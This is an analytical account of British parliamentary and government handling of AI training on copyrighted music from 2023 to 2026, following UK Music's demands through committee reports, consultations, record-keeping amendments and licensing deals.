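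The committee and Njoku-Goodwin differed somewhat on who should negotiate. The committee wanted ministers to help small AI developers by reviewing how these developers could strike "mutually-beneficial arrangements" with rights management organisations and trade bodies. UK Music is a trade body, and Njoku-Goodwin had declined to propose a common agreement. He objected less to a role for rights management organisations such as PRS for Music, since he accepted that a rights holder's representative could make the deal (Q370). Brennan, who had raised those organisations at the hearing, may have influenced his committee's wording, but the minutes don't record who proposed it.

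In the same paragraph, the committee also suggested licensing schemes for "technical material", which would do nothing for music. It said the government should ensure that creators are "well rewarded", in line with the committee's earlier work on the economics of streaming. Njoku-Goodwin had left the reward to commercial negotiation. The committee's version is more attractive for a songwriter whose label or publisher does the negotiating, but the committee didn't explain how ministers should achieve it.

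The largest gap is over record keeping. Njoku-Goodwin wanted a legal duty on every developer to record what it had used. Paragraph 32 asks the government to consider how creative workers can "ensure transparency" and, if necessary, get redress when they suspect that a developer has wrongly used their work. The government could do this without taking any further action. Redress also depends on the records, because a songwriter will have no reason to suspect that a model has learned from her work if it doesn't imitate it.

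The committee's concrete proposal on voices and likenesses came from Equity. The committee asked ministers to ratify the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances by the time they replied to its report (paragraph 62 in the body, 61 in the list of conclusions). The treaty gives performers in films, television and other audiovisual recordings two "moral rights", which protect their reputation rather than their income. They can insist on being named and object to distortions of their performance that would damage their reputation.

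This was poorly suited to the problem the committee had just described. Paragraph 59 explains that performers' rights cover recordings of a performance and copies of those recordings, so an AI that generates a new performance without making either falls outside them. A right to object to changes in a real performance would not obviously help. It would help even less when an AI imitates a singer's voice on an audio track, because the treaty concerns audiovisual work and British law has given performers similar moral rights in sound recordings since 2006. The committee also called more generally for better protection against misuse of likenesses, which is closer to Njoku-Goodwin's request, but it didn't propose a personality right.

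### From *The Times* to the House of Commons

The summary of *Connected tech* calls on the government to "abandon" its plans for the exception, although the body of the report says ministers had already changed course. Music Week's *'AI cannot get a free ride'*, published the same day, followed the summary and said MPs wanted the government to abandon the plans. It also quoted Jo Twist, chief executive of the record labels' body, the BPI, who welcomed the report and wanted AI companies to seek permission and pay.

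That November the Scottish National Party MP Stuart McDonald put the same demand to ministers in the Commons. According to John Whittingdale's website, McDonald said the select committee had called for an end to the proposed exemptions, which the chief executive of UK Music had "succinctly described" as a "green light to music laundering". He almost certainly took the phrase from the committee's report, since he cited the committee in the same sentence and used the words it had quoted. The report's footnote cited a newspaper article for the phrase. Njoku-Goodwin had repeated the "music laundering" charge in his oral evidence (Q356), but the committee that heard it left it out of its report.

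McDonald asked the government to confirm that it would not exempt AI data mining from copyright. Whittingdale, the minister, replied that such copying was an infringement unless a licence or an exception permitted it. He was correct, but he did not say whether ministers would create an exception, which was what McDonald wanted to know. Thangam Debbonaire, Labour's culture spokesperson, complained that the government had not even replied to the report on AI and the creative industries.

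### The government's reply

Governments normally answer a select committee within two months, but this reply took nearly four. It arrived on 20 December 2023 with an apology from the technology minister, Viscount Camrose, and the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee published it on 11 January 2024.

On paragraph 31, the government confirmed that it was "not proceeding with its original proposal" for a broad exception, and agreed that AI developers who reproduce protected works need a licence unless an exception applies. This gave Njoku-Goodwin what he had campaigned for in 2022, though the word "original" left room for a different proposal. The government said the copyright system would continue to reward "investment in creativity", which could mean a record company's money as easily as a songwriter's work, but it did not promise that creators would be well rewarded. It also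 did not respond to the suggestion about licensing schemes for small developers.

In paragraph 32, the committee had asked about trust, transparency and redress. On trust, ministers pointed to £77 million of extra support for the creative industries and to the working group, including AI firms and rights holders, that was drafting the code of practice. They also mentioned a £100 million programme to help priority sectors, including the creative industries, adopt AI. They said nothing specific about how a musician could find out whether a developer had used her work, or what she could do about it. They expected to announce the results of the group's discussions in early 2024.

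In paragraph 33, the committee had also asked for a substantive update by the end of 2023. The reply arrived eleven days before the deadline and was mostly a list of meetings. Ministers called it "vitally important" that AI content should not supplant the work of musicians, filmmakers and journalists, but announced no measure to prevent this.

Equity's request got the most definite response. The government had consulted on draft legislation for the Beijing Treaty between September and November, and expected the treaty to come into force in the second half of 2024, after the committee's deadline. It also acknowledged that the treaty has no specific provisions against deepfakes, and said the Intellectual Property Office would work with other departments to "explore the case for stronger protections" for performers' likenesses.

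## The Lords inquiry and the later course of UK Music's demands

Njoku-Goodwin left UK Music soon after the Commons reports came out. On 31 August 2023 Complete Music Update (2023) reported that he would become the prime minister's director of strategy. UK Music's chairman, Lord Watson, praised his three years there in The Independent's *UK Music chief Jamie Njoku-Goodwin appointed as PM’s director of strategy*. Tom Kiehl became interim chief executive that September, according to Music Week's *UK Music appoints Tom Kiehl as chief executive*, and permanent chief executive in June 2024, according to Complete Music Update's *UK Music names Tom Kiehl as new CEO* (2024). There is no evidence that Njoku-Goodwin's new post affected the government's decisions on copyright.

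### An inquiry without UK Music

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had called the 2022 exception misguided, was by then examining large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. UK Music appears not to have submitted evidence. The list of evidence in the committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) does not include a submission from the organisation, and neither does UK Music's own list.

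UK Parliament's *Large language models* gives the deadline for evidence as 5 September 2023, five days after the news of Njoku-Goodwin's departure. The change of leadership may have made it harder for UK Music to submit evidence, and the inquiry was also mainly about text. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had no music witness at its copyright hearing on 7 November either. It heard from Bosher again, along with the Publishers Association, the information company RELX and a lawyer from Clifford Chance.

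Three of UK Music's members did write to the inquiry: the BPI, the Ivors Academy and PRS for Music. PRS's submission represents only its own view, but it addressed two problems that Njoku-Goodwin had left open in May.

Njoku-Goodwin had not explained what Britain could do about developers who train their models abroad. PRS for Music proposed that Britain admit only AI services that complied with British rules, and that app stores and search engines could demote or block the others. Njoku-Goodwin had also asked for records of training works without saying what the records should contain. PRS wanted developers to disclose where they got their data and what permissions they had sought, and to keep the identifying information attached to each work. It also said that using someone's voice should require their express consent.

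The rule on market access matters most, because without it a licensing requirement applies only to developers who choose to train their models in Britain. The peers did not include such a rule in their copyright recommendations.

### What the developers told the peers

OpenAI told the committee that it was "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". This shows that developers need the material, but it doesn't show that they should get it free. OpenAI's statement also weakens Aaron Bell's suggestion to Njoku-Goodwin that music outside copyright might be enough for training.

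Meta, Stability AI and Microsoft said that limiting access to data could produce worse or more biased models. Microsoft also argued that developers should not need a licence to mine publicly available works to which they had legal access, because copyright does not cover ideas and everyone should have the right to read and learn. Bosher replied that the comparison with reading was misleading, since developers had a commercial purpose. People also read for commercial reasons, however, so a better reply is that reading does not make a copy.

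The developers' practical argument was stronger. A language model may learn from millions of websites, and the IP Federation, which represents companies on intellectual property, thought licensing "not feasible for large scale AI". The argument is less persuasive for music. Three companies control most commercially successful recordings, so a developer could license much of the market by dealing with them and the main publishers and collecting societies.

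Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German AI company Aleph Alpha, said it was not technically possible to trace a generated sentence back to even a handful of sources. That would make it hard to pay musicians according to their influence on each new track. A developer can still keep a record of the files it used without knowing which of them shaped a particular output.

### What the peers concluded

In its report of 2 February 2024, the committee said that tech firms were unfairly using rights holders' data for profit without permission or compensation, and that the government should not "sit on its hands" for a decade while the courts worked out the law. Rob Sherman of Meta had told the peers that the courts might take that long. The peers also feared that judges would decide cases on narrow grounds, as later happened in Getty's case against Stability AI.

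The committee asked ministers to say whether copyright law protected rights holders well enough and, if there was serious uncertainty, to set out options for changing it. It also wanted rights holders to be able to check training data. This went further in one respect than Njoku-Goodwin's request for records, because he had not said who would be able to see them. But the committee wanted to provide for these checks in a voluntary code, while he wanted a legal duty.

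The committee's recommendations also left open whether developers should ask copyright owners for permission first or let them opt out. UK Music opposed even an exception with an opt-out, so the report supported its principle without adopting its position. The recommendations mention voice cloning only as a security risk.

### Why the code of practice failed

The peers were relying on a copyright and AI code that AI firms and rights holders had not yet agreed. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright or AI code*, the talks began in June 2023. Ministers first promised a code by that summer, and Viscount Camrose later told the peers he had hoped for one by the end of the year. On 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report, the government announced that there would be no code.

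The law firm Mishcon de Reya was not surprised, because the two sides were so far apart. They disagreed about whether developers needed permission at all, so they were unlikely to agree on what it should cost. Signing a code that required licences would have weakened a developer's position in court, while rights holders who signed one allowing free mining would have given up what they believed the law already guaranteed. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association had warned the peers in November that the talks would fail unless the government and tech firms first acknowledged how copyright law applied. He also wanted the talks backed by the threat of legislation. Camrose said he might legislate but did not say in whose favour, so each side could hope to do better by waiting.

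Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, replied to the Lords report in April. She restated the basic rule on copying, but said that people disputed how it applied to AI models and that she could not comment on court cases. She agreed that developers should be more open about their training data and promised further work on what was feasible.

Stowell (2024), the committee's chair, called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". She pointed out that ministers could announce a plan to clarify the law without commenting on any court case. Donelan's refusal to comment therefore did not answer the committee's main question. In a second letter, on 16 May, Donelan conceded that the solution might require "legal clarification of the copyright framework". Six days later, Rishi Sunak called a general election, which his party lost.

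### Three more reports before the election

On 10 April the Culture, Media and Sport Committee had published its report *Creator remuneration*. The committee concluded that the existing situation favoured AI developers, and asked ministers to set a deadline after which they would legislate to end the deadlock. UK Music's list, which may not be complete, includes no submission to this inquiry, but it does include three responses on generative AI to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, in 2024.

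The all-party parliamentary group on music gave record keeping clearer support. Practice Source's *Urgent action needed to stop AI developers from destroying artists careers* reports that on 1 May the group called for an AI bill that would make companies keep an auditable record of all the music they used. Njoku-Goodwin had requested nearly the same thing a year earlier. But an all-party group is an informal association of MPs and peers, not a select committee, and UK Music provided this one's secretariat. The group's report therefore shows that sympathetic politicians had adopted the demand, but it is not an independent test of it.

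The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on AI governance on 28 May, during the election campaign. It went much further than the interim report that had quoted Njoku-Goodwin. The committee thought a settlement would inevitably include payment for past infringements and a licensing framework for future use, and would probably need a new authority to run it. It said the government should impose a settlement if the two sides could not agree. Njoku-Goodwin had not asked for back payments. He might have disliked the new authority, since he wanted neither the government nor UK Music to set rates.

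### The exception returns

The proposed exception returned, as Fleming had feared, when the new Labour government opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024. The government's preferred option would have let developers mine works for any purpose unless the owner opted out, and would have required more openness about training data. This was milder than the 2022 plan, which had no opt-out.

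An opt-out works badly for music. A musician can put a notice on her own website telling AI companies not to copy her songs, but she doesn't control the fan videos, lyrics pages and pirate sites where copies also appear. She would also have to opt out before a developer trained a model on her songs, because the developer cannot easily remove their influence afterwards.

The two Commons committees that had reported separately in 2023 held a joint hearing on the plan. According to The Star's *Human artists could disappear if copyright not protected from AI* (2025), the composer Max Richter told them that AI training would "impoverish" human creators and make music blander. About 88% of respondents to the government's online survey wanted developers to obtain licences in every case, and only 3% chose the government's option. Creative workers had organised to respond, so these figures measure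 how strongly they felt rather than what the public thought.

The technology industry's case was about investment. In a March 2026 Wired-Gov article, the trade association techUK argued that clearer rules on data mining would help Britain attract companies that develop, adapt and use AI. Licences may also favour the largest companies, because Google can pay for a catalogue that a start-up cannot afford. That is a good reason to make licences cheap and simple for small firms, but a weaker one for making musicians supply their work free, since the exception would benefit Google too.

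Start-ups had differing interests. James Smith, chief executive of Human Native AI, told MPs that his company was trying to make data easier for AI developers to license, according to a parliamentary transcript. The company belonged to the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for new technology firms, but a broad copyright exception would have removed much of the demand for its service.

UK Music finally gave evidence on AI to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 4 November 2025. According to the committee's transcript, Kiehl was one of four witnesses at the first session of a new inquiry into AI and copyright, and he objected to companies scraping music without consent. UK Music's list shows no written submission to this inquiry either.

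The committee reported on 6 March 2026, after hearing 21 witnesses and receiving 29 written submissions, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*. The committee opposed a new copyright exception with an opt-out. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) explains that the peers blamed unlicensed copying and a lack of transparency, not outdated law. Complete Music Update (2026) wrote that the peers had endorsed practically everything the music industry wanted.

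One of their economic arguments was weak. Music Week's *UK Music welcomes House Of Lords report* repeats the committee's comparison between creative industries worth £124 billion and an AI sector worth £12 billion. IT and software make up the largest part of the creative industries as officially defined, and many of those companies would gain from cheaper AI. The comparison also leaves out whatever AI adds to the output of other industries.

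The government published its own report on 18 March 2026 and abandoned its preference for the opt-out. In May, ministers replied to the Lords report but still declined to rule out a broad exception, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. They said developers needed licences unless an existing exception applied, and did not plan to intervene in the licensing market.

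Even a permanent promise would not close the gap that PRS identified in 2023. In November 2025 the High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A company could therefore train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without the model counting as an infringing copy. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The outcome may matter more to musicians than whether Parliament creates an exception, since most leading developers train their models outside Britain.

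### Records of training works

Record keeping came closest to becoming law in 2025, when Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led repeated attempts to amend it to make AI developers tell copyright owners which works they had used. The Lords backed her, but the government used its Commons majority to remove the amendments, and the peers gave way in June. The Act required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, but did not require developers to disclose the works they used.

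In March 2026 the Lords committee again asked for a legal duty, this time on large AI providers. The government replied that most respondents to its consultation wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much detail developers should give. It planned to monitor the effect of foreign rules and publish a review of best practice, but gave no date for it. When a petition for compulsory disclosure passed 10,000 signatures, ministers pointed to the same review in their reply of 27 August (text in Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*).

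The disagreement about detail has practical consequences. The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary describes the main collections and websites, not every song. A songwriter could learn from it that a developer copied from a video site, but not whether it copied her song. The record Njoku-Goodwin demanded would help her only if it listed individual works and she could search it.

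### Voices and likenesses

By March 2026 both the government and the Lords committee thought existing law might not protect people from unauthorised digital replicas, which imitate their voice or appearance. Ministers and peers agreed more closely on this issue than on the others Njoku-Goodwin had raised, although it was the demand he had developed least.

Ministers would have to decide how far protection should go. The Lords committee also wanted action against AI output "in the style of" a creator, according to the techUK article. A right over one's own voice can be fairly narrow, as the Bette Midler case showed, but a right over style could stop young bands from sounding like the musicians they admire. Confining the right to AI would avoid this, but judges would still have to decide what counts as a style. Njoku-Goodwin's defence of songwriters who absorb the music around them is a good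 argument against creating a right over style.

By October the consultation that ministers had promised for the summer had not begun. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October to ask when it would start and which minister was responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She requested answers by 30 October. The government had reorganised its departments, and in July Kanishka Narayan had become the first AI minister in the Cabinet (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*).

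### Licences after lawsuits

By the end of 2025 some AI companies had signed the kind of agreement that Njoku-Goodwin had wanted when he said he knew of none seeking a licence. Universal Music made a deal with the AI music service Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music made deals with Udio and its rival Suno in November. A smaller company, Klay, signed with Universal, Warner and Sony.

The order of events supports his complaint. Suno and Udio trained their models and launched their services first. The three big record companies sued them in American courts in June 2024, and Suno acknowledged that its training data included essentially all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. Universal's deal with Udio and Warner's deals with both companies settled their parts of the lawsuits. The record companies got these deals by suing in the United States rather than through a change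 in British policy.

The deals also confirm a worry that Bosher and Bell had raised at his hearing. The companies keep most of the terms secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much reaches musicians. Universal and Warner said their artists could choose whether to take part, which gives those artists some contractual control over their voices, but singers without a record company get no such offer. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the Lords committee that licensing deals were emerging but tended to involve large organisations, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

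Collective licensing could help smaller musicians, as Kevin Brennan suggested to Njoku-Goodwin in 2023. STIM, the Swedish counterpart of PRS, introduced a collective licence for AI training in September 2025. The British government has so far responded with a working group on support for smaller creators.
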